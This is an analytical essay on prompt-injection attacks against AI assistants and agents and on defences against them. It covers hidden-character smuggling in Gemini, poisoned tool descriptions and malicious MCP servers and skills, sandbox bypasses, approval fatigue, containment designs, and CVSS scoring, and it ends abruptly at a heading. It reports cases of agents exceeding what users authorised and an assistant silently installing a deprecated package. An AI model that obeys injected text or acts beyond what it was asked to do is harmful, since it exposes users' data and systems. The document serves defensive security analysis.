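Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail tested several assistants in 2025. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reported that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were susceptible, while Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot had protections. The article describes the technique as writing in a tiny font, which understates the problem, because the characters are invisible at any size. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* attributes the weakness to Gemini's input processing, which passed every character to the model, including the invisible ones.

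Writing as vict0ni, Markopoulos described a calendar version in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*. The recipient saw an event called "Meeting", but Gemini read out a title that also described the meeting as optional. He could also change the organiser's identity and the meeting link that Gemini reported. The attack did not require the recipient to accept the invitation.

According to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*, he reported the problem to Google in September 2025. Google declined to treat it as a security bug. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes the company as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving a person) and that acting on it "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

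This argument has some merit. An attacker can also lie in visible text, and a user who believes a false invitation can be harmed either way. Markopoulos's calendar examples changed only what Gemini told the user, not the user's account. The first line of Google's table required an injection to change the victim's account or assets as well as being hidden, so the refusal was consistent with that line. The refusal is harder to reconcile with the second line, which covered injections into tools whose responses inform decisions affecting the victim. Users make such decisions when they rely on Gemini's response to choose whether to attend a meeting or which link to open.

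Google's claim that a fix would not help is weaker. Removing the hidden characters would not prevent ordinary deception, but it would stop an attack that even a careful reader of the invitation could not detect. Three competing assistants already resisted the attack, so protection was evidently practical.

In November 2025 Johann Rehberger tested Antigravity, Google's new AI code editor, which uses Gemini and can run commands. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, he demonstrated that hidden characters in a file could lead Antigravity to download and run a program. The attack did not depend on the user believing a false message. Rehberger wrote that he had first reported the weakness when Gemini was still called Bard, and that Google had not addressed it in the model or its API.

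Google's refusal may have been reasonable for an assistant that only read text aloud, but the same model went into a product that could do far more. A related trick, which hides text behind an emoji, still worked on Gemini in January 2026, according to FireTail's *Peek a Boo 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026). The trick worked on Grok on the second attempt and failed on four other assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude.

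### Threat models that arrive after the report

Antigravity also shows how calling a flaw "documented" can become an excuse. Google built the product on code licensed from another editor, Windsurf, and in May 2025 Rehberger had reported to Windsurf several of the flaws he found in Antigravity. By his account, Google began listing known issues publicly only after researchers started sending reports about the new product. He guessed that the launch had caught Google's security team off guard.

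Willison noted that the list included data theft and code execution through prompt injection, that Google was working on fixes, and that listed issues could not earn a bounty. His post also mentions a report that Google had flagged as "intended behavior". If that report described one of the listed issues, Google was fixing behaviour it had also called intended.

Excluding known issues from a bounty is defensible, because a company has little reason to pay for a problem it already knows about. But a known-issues page published after the first reports is not evidence that earlier users had accepted the risk. That depends on what Google had said when they installed the editor.

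The wording of a warning matters as well as its date. According to a Hacker News discussion reproduced by Brian Lovin, Google acknowledges on its page that the agent is cautious with sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement". This is useful to an engineer who finds it, but the page is on a site for bug hunters. Users of the editor see a different message. The security company Mindgard reported that Antigravity asks them whether they trust the people who wrote a folder's contents and warns of data theft or data loss, which in Mindgard's view greatly understates what an attacker could do. If a user answers no, the assistant never finishes loading.

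So the user could either accept an incomplete warning or do without the product's main features. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes Google's approach as a disclaimer about existing risks. A disclaimer can inform a user's choice only if it states the serious outcomes and the user can refuse and still have a usable product.

Vendors sometimes need to revise a threat model after a report, because no one can foresee every combination of tools. Microsoft published its Windows criteria in September 2018 and added the administrator-to-kernel exclusion four months later. It has since added boundaries as well as exclusions, and a dated list of revisions lets outsiders check which rule applied at the time of a report. A vendor can reasonably apply a late revision to the next report, but using it to decide that the previous researcher found nothing is much harder to justify.

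When a vendor promises a security boundary, researchers can test it, and the vendor can't easily call a failure expected behaviour. Google gave Antigravity a high-security setting that runs commands in a sandbox and restricts network access. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* reported in 2026 that an attacker could still use prompt injection to bypass this setting and run their own code.

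Anthropic's position is less clear on these tests. It referred to a "current" threat model in its refusal, but its quoted replies do not cite a published version that LayerX or a customer could have consulted beforehand. A careful reader of the documentation on local servers could work out how much damage an extension might do, but not that Anthropic considered it acceptable for a stranger's calendar entry to trigger the extension.

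## A third view: no patch is complete, so limit what the assistant can reach

LayerX and Anthropic disagree over whether the calendar attack exposed a vulnerability. Some security practitioners think the answer matters less than either company supposes. They doubt that anyone can make an assistant immune to hostile text while it reads strangers' messages and chains tools together. They would rather assume some injections will succeed and limit in advance what the assistant can reach.

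### Who argues for containment

David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made this argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Developers can prevent it by keeping text and commands separate, but he argues that language models offer no equivalent. Hardy had a remedy for his confused compiler, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

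He therefore recommends "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards", meaning ordinary code that enforces the same limit whatever the model generates. If a system's owners can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, made a similar case at a London conference in June 2026. He contributes to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fogel wants defenders to limit what an agent can do after an injection and to monitor it quickly enough to intervene. He also warned that containment can fail, as in some attacks where the agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox.

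Two of the practitioners who commented to CSO Online on LayerX's report also discussed controls other than a patch. Roy Ben Alta, who had said that nobody can "fix" agents chaining actions, called for "proper deployment controls", with companies deciding which extensions to allow and monitoring their use. Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, was less confident in such controls. He said that AI extensions don't manage identity and privileges the way a mature operating system does. He compared a company's controls to the ropes around a wrestling ring, which don't govern what happens inside it.

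OpenAI accepts that no patch is complete but expects more from improving the model. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), it concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. The company trained an automated attacker to find new injections, then retrained its browser agent to resist them. In one test, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but an email the attacker had planted made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

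### How often attacks still succeed

A defence that stops known attacks can still fail against an attack designed to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, often after trying a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker observes the result, rewrites the text and tries again. These succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

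One of the twelve, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful injection presented the attacker's instruction as a step that the user's task required, so repeating the task didn't help. The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave its attackers ample computing power. The results don't predict how later models will perform, but they show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of safety.

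*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive injections, offers some support for containment. Its attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, 33.4% against DataFilter, which tries to remove instructions from outside text, and 28.0% against PIGuard, a classifier that flags suspicious text. Progent, which limits the agent's actions by checking each tool call against a policy, reduced the rate to 7.7%.

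Vendors' own figures have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, attackers would succeed within a hundred attempts about 99% of the time, so some targets evidently resist repeated attacks, but attackers who made a hundred attempts still succeeded more often than not.

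How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to the system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model, browser attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time without added safeguards, down from 31.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Both figures are for models that reasoned at length before acting. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of Anthropic's models in the same test, at 0.93%. Greater capability doesn't guarantee resistance, since the rate for the powerful Mythos 5 was 29.7%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved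 browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios.

OpenAI uses its own tests, so its figures are not directly comparable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from earlier in 2026. OpenAI describes that model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly more robust".

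These results are evidence against the claim that training can't help much. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Real attackers also search for whatever still works. And a browser test doesn't show how a desktop assistant will behave with a third-party command runner attached.

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models to check, before acting, whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. After the training, off-the-shelf injections succeeded in an average of 0.48% of attempts against one small model and 0.43% against another. Adaptive attackers, with about 250 tries per case, succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases across three models. The 10% was for GPT-OSS-20B, where the same kind of attack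 had succeeded 92.5% of the time before the training.

That 10% is four cases out of 40, so a standard 95% interval runs from about 3% to 24%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the researchers picked the 40 cases because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected model on them. The rate on ordinary tasks may well be lower. But the model rewriting the injections was small, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might achieve more.

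He and colleagues also found reason to be cautious when a vendor says it has trained on thousands of attacks. One automated tool's attacks succeeded on 68.75% of the training tasks and another's on 33.39%. Yet a model trained on the first tool's attacks failed in 19 of the 40 cases at its worst, while one trained on the second's failed in 11. They blame this partly on the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks.

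The calendar case is hard to address with this kind of training. He and colleagues count an injection as successful when the agent carries out a task other than the user's. LayerX's user had asked Claude to take care of whatever was in the calendar, so a model could reasonably have concluded that running the build file was the user's task.

### Sandboxing the local server

With a sandbox, the model could read the same calendar entry and make the same mistake, but the command could do less damage. Claude Desktop would start Desktop Commander inside a virtual machine or a restricted process and give it access to one project folder. The operating system would block the rest of the disk and, if the user wished, the network, regardless of the wording in the calendar entry.

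Blocking the network would have stopped LayerX's attack at the download. If the network had been open, the build file would have run but could not have read the user's other documents or saved logins. The attacker could still have stolen or damaged the project, or used the laptop's connection to attack something else.

Much of a command runner's value comes from the access that a sandbox removes. A programmer may want it to install a package from the internet, tidy the Downloads folder or upload code with an existing login. Each job requires another opening in the sandbox, which an attacker can also use. Agents confined to a browser already lack this access, so they can't do the local work that people install Desktop Commander to do.

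Sandboxes can also have bugs, as the bypass of Google's high-security setting in Antigravity showed. And they offer little protection when a tool can do harm through access it has been given outside the sandbox. An assistant in a perfect sandbox can still delete every meeting if the user has let it edit the calendar.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task requires. David C recommends a version from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this version, when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level.

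In the calendar case, the assistant would start the conversation with the user's privileges. After it read an entry from a stranger, it could do only what the stranger could do. A stranger can't run commands on the user's laptop, so the application would withdraw Desktop Commander for the rest of the conversation. This would block the attack even if nobody recognised the entry as malicious.

Applied strictly, the rule would also remove much of what people want from a calendar assistant. A stranger can't send email from the user's account or move the user's other meetings, so the assistant couldn't do either after reading a stranger's invitation. The application would have to reliably identify who wrote each entry. Otherwise, programmers who schedule nightly jobs in a calendar could no longer do so.

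People can apply a rougher version themselves by using the calendar and the command runner in separate conversations. They would have to copy any instructions across by hand, which is slower but gives them a chance to read what they are passing on. OpenAI similarly advises Atlas users to browse while logged out, or to sign in only to the sites a task needs, and to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". LayerX's request to "take care of it" was just as broad. The advice is sensible, but much of an agent's appeal is that people can hand it vague chores.

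### Keeping outside text away from the choice of tools

A more selective design lets the assistant use a stranger's text as data but not as a reason to call a tool. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does this in four steps:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program containing the tool calls it expects to need.
2. Ordinary software runs that program.
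3. When the program needs a fact from an email or calendar entry, a quarantined model reads the text and returns a value, such as a date. This model has no tools.
4. The software records where each value came from and checks it against a policy before a sensitive tool call.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to move tomorrow's meetings with Anna to Friday. The request determines which tools the program will call, and the calendar supplies only the times. A calendar entry with instructions to download a project has no effect, because the program contains no command to download anything.

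LayerX's request is harder to handle because the privileged model has not read the calendar when it writes the program, so it can't plan the right response to an entry, whether legitimate or malicious. It could list the events and stop, or ask what the user wants done. If the user had explicitly asked it to run the job named in the calendar, the program would include a command. The policy could then block that command or ask for approval, because its contents came from an outside source.

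He and colleagues compared CaMeL with other defences on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated everyday tasks for agents. The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, against fixed attacks.

| Defence | Method | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No added protection | 33.29% | 61.86% | 44.48% |
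| PIGuard | Discards outside text that a classifier flags | 3.33% | 63.92% | 33.76% |
| CaMeL | Plans tool calls before reading outside text | 1.71% | 57.73% | 37.05% |
| PIPETTE | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 0.48% | 64.95% | 57.86% |

Without an attack, the model completed four fewer tasks out of 97 with CaMeL than without it. Llama-8B, another small model, completed one more task with CaMeL, so the loss was neither large nor consistent. Both models failed many of the tasks with or without CaMeL. A stronger assistant, which can change its plan as it learns more, might lose more from having to commit to a plan early.

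PIPETTE did better than CaMeL on every measure in the table, but its own developers ran the comparison and tested CaMeL only with fixed attacks. CaMeL's main advantage should appear when an attacker can keep rewriting the text, because no wording can add a tool to a program that the software is already running. An attacker might still corrupt a value that the program uses, such as the address for a reply.

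### Separating dangerous abilities

Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". To steal information, an attacker needs something worth taking, a way to give the assistant instructions and a way to send the information out. If any of these is missing, the theft should fail. Meta's "Rule of Two", as Fogel described it in Poireault's report, lets an agent have no more than two of the three in a session unless a person approves its actions.

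A command runner with access to the user's account lets an agent read private files and send them over the network. The Rule of Two would bar such an agent from also reading untrusted content, such as a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations. That would have stopped LayerX's attack, but it would also stop a programming assistant from reading a public bug report and testing a repair in the same session without approval, which such tools routinely do.

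Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro described a stricter rule to The Decoder. He adds long-term storage as a fourth ability and would let an agent use only two of the four at once. Storage can undermine a rule that applies only within one session, because an agent may save a stranger's text and read it later, when it has different tools. Schneider says agents often use all four abilities because this makes them more powerful. He has little objection if people take that risk knowingly, but thinks many take it without much thought.

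Fogel cautioned that researchers have already demonstrated attacks with only two of the three properties. Sabotage is one example. A stranger who wants to wipe a disk must get text to the assistant and have it run a command, but doesn't need to read a private file or send anything out. The trifecta is therefore a better guide to data theft than to remote code execution.

### Whether this view excuses vendors

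A vendor could use the claim that no patch is complete to avoid fixing ordinary bugs. When Salt Labs found that ChatGPT did not check who had started a plugin installation, OpenAI could have replied, truthfully, that every language model is vulnerable to manipulation. But the missing check was in ordinary software, and OpenAI could add it. Anthropic's spokesperson came closer to that answer when she told CSO Online that all language models are susceptible to prompt injection. But LayerX had also criticised what the application let the model do next, a choice Anthropic can change.

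Vendors could also take Fisher's comments as a reason to wait. He said that no AI company can fix "what isn't well defined", and that without a common standard a vendor could at best produce its own piecemeal system of permissions. A common standard would help, but a company can sandbox its own command runner without one.

The reply to the objection is that containment adds ordinary software that vendors have to get right. If a sandbox exposes a folder it should have blocked, or CaMeL's software loses track of where a value came from, an engineer can reproduce the failure and repair it. A vendor that relies on these barriers can't dismiss a flaw in one of them as an unavoidable property of language models. Partial fixes are also worth making, since the drop from 31.5% to 3.70% in Anthropic's browser tests meant almost nine-tenths fewer successful attacks.

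David C mainly advises the people who design these systems. He recalls that SQL injection caused about a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare, and fears developers will repeat the pattern with AI. Ben Alta gives more of the work to the companies that deploy the software. That suits an employer with a security team, but someone using Claude Desktop at home can restrict an extension only as far as the application and their own technical skill allow.

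## Do installing and approving an extension amount to consent?

When Anthropic declined LayerX's report, it advised users to be as careful with MCP servers as with other third-party software. It gave a similar answer when OX Security, which sells software-security tools, reported a problem with how MCP starts local servers. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic as saying that the attack "requires explicit user permission" and the user can approve or deny the change. OX replied that "developers are not security engineers".

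Anthropic's argument assumes that users can tell a safe extension from a harmful one before installing it, and that they understand the actions they later approve. There is now evidence on both assumptions.

### Judging an extension before installing it

Security teams have long judged software by who published it, what code it runs and whether anyone has altered it. OX's *Plug and Pray* report examined how well those checks work for AI extensions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OX analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, agent skills, and packages from npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python code. A skill is mostly written instructions, which the application adds to the text the model reads.

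| OX's finding | MCP servers | Skills | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% | Flagged items only |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% | Flagged items only |
| Malicious in the first version OX saw | 82% | – | Can only mean flagged items |
| Identifiable source owner | 70% | – | Unclear whether all or flagged |
| Runs on the publisher's own infrastructure | 67% | – | Unclear whether all or flagged |

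The first three rows describe suspicious extensions, so the 22% isn't the share of all MCP servers that contain hostile instructions. Northecho scanned 1,139 servers for such instructions, flagged seven, checked those by hand and confirmed none. Two of the seven were security tools that contained the suspect phrases because they search for them. Northecho's rules may have missed subtler wording, but its result suggests that servers with hostile instructions are uncommon.

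The last two rows matter more for consent. OX could identify a source owner for 93% of npm packages, compared with 70% of MCP servers. When a server runs on its publisher's machines, outsiders can't check that the deployed code matches the published code. Most MCP servers can't be checked this way if the 67% covers all of them, but if it covers only the flagged ones, it is mainly evidence that attackers often host their own servers.

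Ordinary care would have helped in the first publicly known case of a malicious MCP server. Postmark, an email delivery company, had an official server on GitHub but had not published it on npm. In September 2025 a developer uploaded a copy to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Postmark said it had no involvement, and it tells customers to use only packages listed in its documentation.

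The Hacker News' *First malicious MCP server found* (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, and that the package had 1,643 downloads in total. This makes it hard to believe the account from Koi, the security company that found the added line, that the tool had won developers' trust over fifteen clean versions. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is also shaky, because it assumed 1,500 downloads a week and guessed how many of the downloaded copies were in use.

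Carefully reviewing each email before approving it would not have exposed the theft. An approval prompt shows the tool call the model generated, and the fake server's code added the developer as a recipient of every email after receiving that call.

Skills have had similar problems. In 2026 the security company Snyk audited almost 4,000 skills, including skills from ClawHub, the marketplace for the personal assistant OpenClaw. Snyk found at least one critical problem in 534 of them, or 13.4%. Critical problems included exposed passwords and keys as well as malware and prompt injection, so some of the developers may have been careless rather than malicious. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), based partly on a manual review of hundreds of skills, also reports malicious skills in real use.

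Reading a skill before installing it doesn't fully show what it will do. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), the security company Noma points out that a skill's effect depends on the state of the conversation. A company can log each call to an MCP tool and match it to a known action, but it can't list in advance everything a skill's instructions might lead a model to do.

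### What the directories check

Phone users rarely inspect an app's code, because they rely on the app store to do it. OX Security tested whether MCP registries, which list servers for people to install, offer similar protection. It submitted a trial entry that imitated a malicious server to 11 registries, and nine accepted it. OX's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* says that those nine did no review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked the entry, but it doesn't explain what happened at the remaining registry. One submission per registry is too few to measure how often a registry catches harmful servers, but the result shows that a listing is poor evidence of safety.

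OX advises people to install only from official directories, such as GitHub's, but these don't all check the same things. The official MCP Registry checks that whoever lists a package controls it. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describes a 2026 bug that let some packages skip this check when another registry was too busy to respond. Even when the check works, it doesn't show that a package is safe to use. The developer behind postmark-mcp controlled that npm package, so an ownership check alone would not have caught the theft. Anthropic reviews its own directory, but the review doesn't include a security audit.

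Some companies also scan skills automatically. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR got a harmless fake skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and that AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. Because the skill was harmless, the scanners didn't clearly fail by passing it. The test is better evidence of how far an unknown author's skill can spread, though the 26,000 figure comes from AIR, which sells a scanner.

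Older registries took a long time to become safer. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* recounts that npm didn't require maintainers of its top packages to use two-factor authentication until 2022, and made signed records of where a package was built generally available in 2023. SecureWorld goes too far in claiming that AI extensions have none of these protections, since many MCP servers are npm packages and can use npm's. But the comparison does weaken Anthropic's advice to treat extensions with the same caution as "other third-party software", because developers spent 15 years building signals of trust for that software, and users will often find fewer of them for extensions.

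Sometimes the assistant chooses the extension, and a user who never heard the package's name can't have judged its publisher. Glow Labs studied coding sessions in which an assistant had installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, meaning one its developers had abandoned. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that in 98% of these sessions the model appeared to have supplied the package name from its training data. In one, the user asked for "a GitHub MCP" and got an archived server, although GitHub maintains a current one. In another, the assistant looked the package up, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user. Glow Labs looked only at sessions with deprecated servers, so the 98% doesn't measure how often assistants choose badly.

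### Instructions in a tool's description

Most users never read a tool's full description, but the model does. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs used this difference to demonstrate an attack it called tool poisoning. It added instructions to the description of a tool for adding two numbers, directing the model to read a private login key from the user's computer and pass it to the tool as an extra input. The code editor Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its window didn't display the whole input, so the call looked like simple addition.

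Invariant also showed that a poisoned tool description can change how the model uses a different, legitimate tool, because the model reads all the descriptions together. This works even if the model never calls the malicious tool. In one example, the description of an unrelated tool made the model send emails to the attacker instead of the intended recipient.

A server can also change a description after the user has approved it. Invariant built a server that offered a "fact of the day" and later replaced its harmless description with a malicious one. The new text led the assistant to send the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp server. Even a user who read the original description carefully would have had good reason to approve it.

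*MCP Tool Poisoning* reports a larger test of 20 models on adversarial versions of 353 real tools. On average, the models followed the tools' hidden instructions 36.5% of the time, and the worst did so 72.8% of the time. More capable models were often more susceptible, apparently because they follow instructions more reliably. The models tested were older ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's newer models do much better in browser tests, but those tests put the hostile text in web pages, which a model has more reason to distrust than the description of a tool it has been given.

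Extensions can change in other ways too. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned popular skills and later added code that steals credentials. One family of these skills was downloaded 1.7 million times. A remote server's address can also change hands. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (2026) reports that OX checked 5,095 server addresses and found that more than 2% no longer led anywhere. Some of those were for sale, and a buyer could impersonate the server that used to be there.

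An application can reduce the risk of an approved extension being swapped for another by recording a fingerprint of the approved version and refusing anything that doesn't match. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* claims that attackers could bypass this check in four major coding assistants and replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one. That would be an ordinary bug, and AIR tells users to update. But while the bug was present, a user's approval of the trusted plugin would have carried over to the malicious one.

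### How carefully people read approval prompts

Claude Code traditionally asked before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, and a perfectly attentive user would have approved them too. The 93% figure alone therefore can't prove that human review was not working, although Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* took it as proof.

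Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence, from a study the company paid for in which 1,053 professional testers used the assistant on coding tasks. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command came early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. This decline is known as approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

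Some of the carelessness may have come from the set-up. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake wouldn't have harmed them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts with an automatic check. But the testers were professionals who knew someone was evaluating them. Even if people are three times as careful on their own computers, most would still approve the dangerous command.

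Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, since more than four in five testers approved the command even early on. Many may not have known what it would do, or may have assumed the assistant wouldn't propose something harmful.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks. They may often have done so because they wanted the work done differently, so this figure doesn't measure security awareness. But it suggests that people engage more with a question about their goals than with a line of code.

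The wording of an approval can also hide how much it allows. OX tested this on Claude Code running Haiku 3.5, a small and by then old model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a malicious server requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a file called .env, where programmers often keep passwords, and received it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour of "always allow", and that the model's ability to spot malicious content was not a security boundary. The reply describes the setting accurately, but the user had seen only the request for a harmless file when they gave an approval that also covered .env.

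Glow Labs found a more serious case in the deprecated server for Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser. The user approved web browsing, but a bug in the server let a prompt injection use that permission to start any program on the computer. Even a user who fully understood the permission as described would not have known that it allowed this. Help Net Security reports that nobody has yet been seen exploiting the bug.

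### Why vendors offer modes with fewer prompts

Constant permission prompts defeat much of the purpose of an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that under the cautious default "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Many users had already found ways around the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Users also commonly permitted every command that starts with the name of a programming language, such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

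Anthropic's option for disabling every prompt has "dangerously" in its name, and the company calls it "unsafe in most situations". A developer who types that name has at least received a warning, though it gives little information about who might exploit the option.

In August 2026 Anthropic made a middle option, auto mode, the default for many Claude Code users. A second model checks the riskier tool calls against rules and the user's requests, and blocks those that seem dangerous or unauthorised. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of 1,053 testers. The testers had caught only six of the 116 it missed, so also asking a person would have stopped few more.

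These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and other tests gave worse results. When Anthropic first described auto mode, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

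Auto mode's standard rules cover running code copied from outside repositories, which LayerX's calendar entry led Claude Desktop to do. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's published results for auto mode are all from Claude Code, so they don't establish whether the check would stop LayerX's attack in Claude Desktop.

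### What consent can and cannot cover

A user can consent to running a particular version of an extension from a publisher they have identified, with access they understand. They can also consent to a specific command that the application displays in full, or knowingly turn off approval prompts and accept that the assistant may make mistakes. In these cases Anthropic's comparison with other software is fair, and a user who ignored a clear warning bears some responsibility.

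Consent can't reasonably cover things that were hidden from the user or didn't exist when they agreed. These include a description rewritten after approval, an input the approval window left out, whatever a server's code does after receiving a call, and a stranger's instructions that arrive through a tool the user approved for another purpose, as in LayerX's demonstration. Users also can't consent for other people. The emails that postmark-mcp copied could have included password resets and invoices meant for customers who had never heard of the extension.

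The study of testers also counts against LayerX's side. Rock Lambros wanted a confirmation gate between the calendar and the command runner, but if professionals approve a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time, such a gate would probably stop few attacks. Roy Paz proposed asking once, before calendar entries may trigger commands at all. That might work better, though this is a guess no one has tested. The question would come up rarely and would be about what the user wants the assistant to do, more like the plans that people often reject.

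## How severe are these flaws?

LayerX gave its calendar attack a CVSS score of 10.0, the highest possible. An assessor produces a CVSS score by making eight judgements about a flaw and putting them through a formula. In the calendar case, three of those judgements are debatable, and changing them can lower the score to 7.5.

### How CVSS produces a score

FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, defines eight base metrics in version 3.1. The assessor picks a value for each, and most values have a fixed number.

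| Metric | What the assessor decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (with changed scope, low is 0.68 and high 0.5) |
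| User interaction | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses into another security authority | Unchanged or changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (three metrics) | How badly the attack exposes data, corrupts it or blocks access | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

Scope changes when a flaw in a program under one security authority damages something under another. A security authority is anything that enforces access rules, such as an operating system or a sandbox. For example, scope changes when a web page escapes the browser's sandbox and reads the user's files.

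The calculation has four steps:

1. Combine the three kinds of damage: D = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability).
2. Work out the impact. With unchanged scope it is 6.42 × D. With changed scope it is 7.52 × (D − 0.029) − 3.25 × (D − 0.02)¹⁵.
3. Work out the exploitability: 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction.
4. Add impact to exploitability, multiply by 1.08 if scope has changed, reduce anything above 10 to 10, and round up to one decimal place.

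A flaw with no impact scores 0 however easy it is to exploit. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) uses the same formula. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* rounds scores up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1, while 4.00 stays at 4.0. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or more as Critical.

The formula's strange constants come from curve-fitting. FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups by judgement, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those groups. The working group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a gap of 0.4 between two scores may mean very little.

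### Scoring the calendar attack

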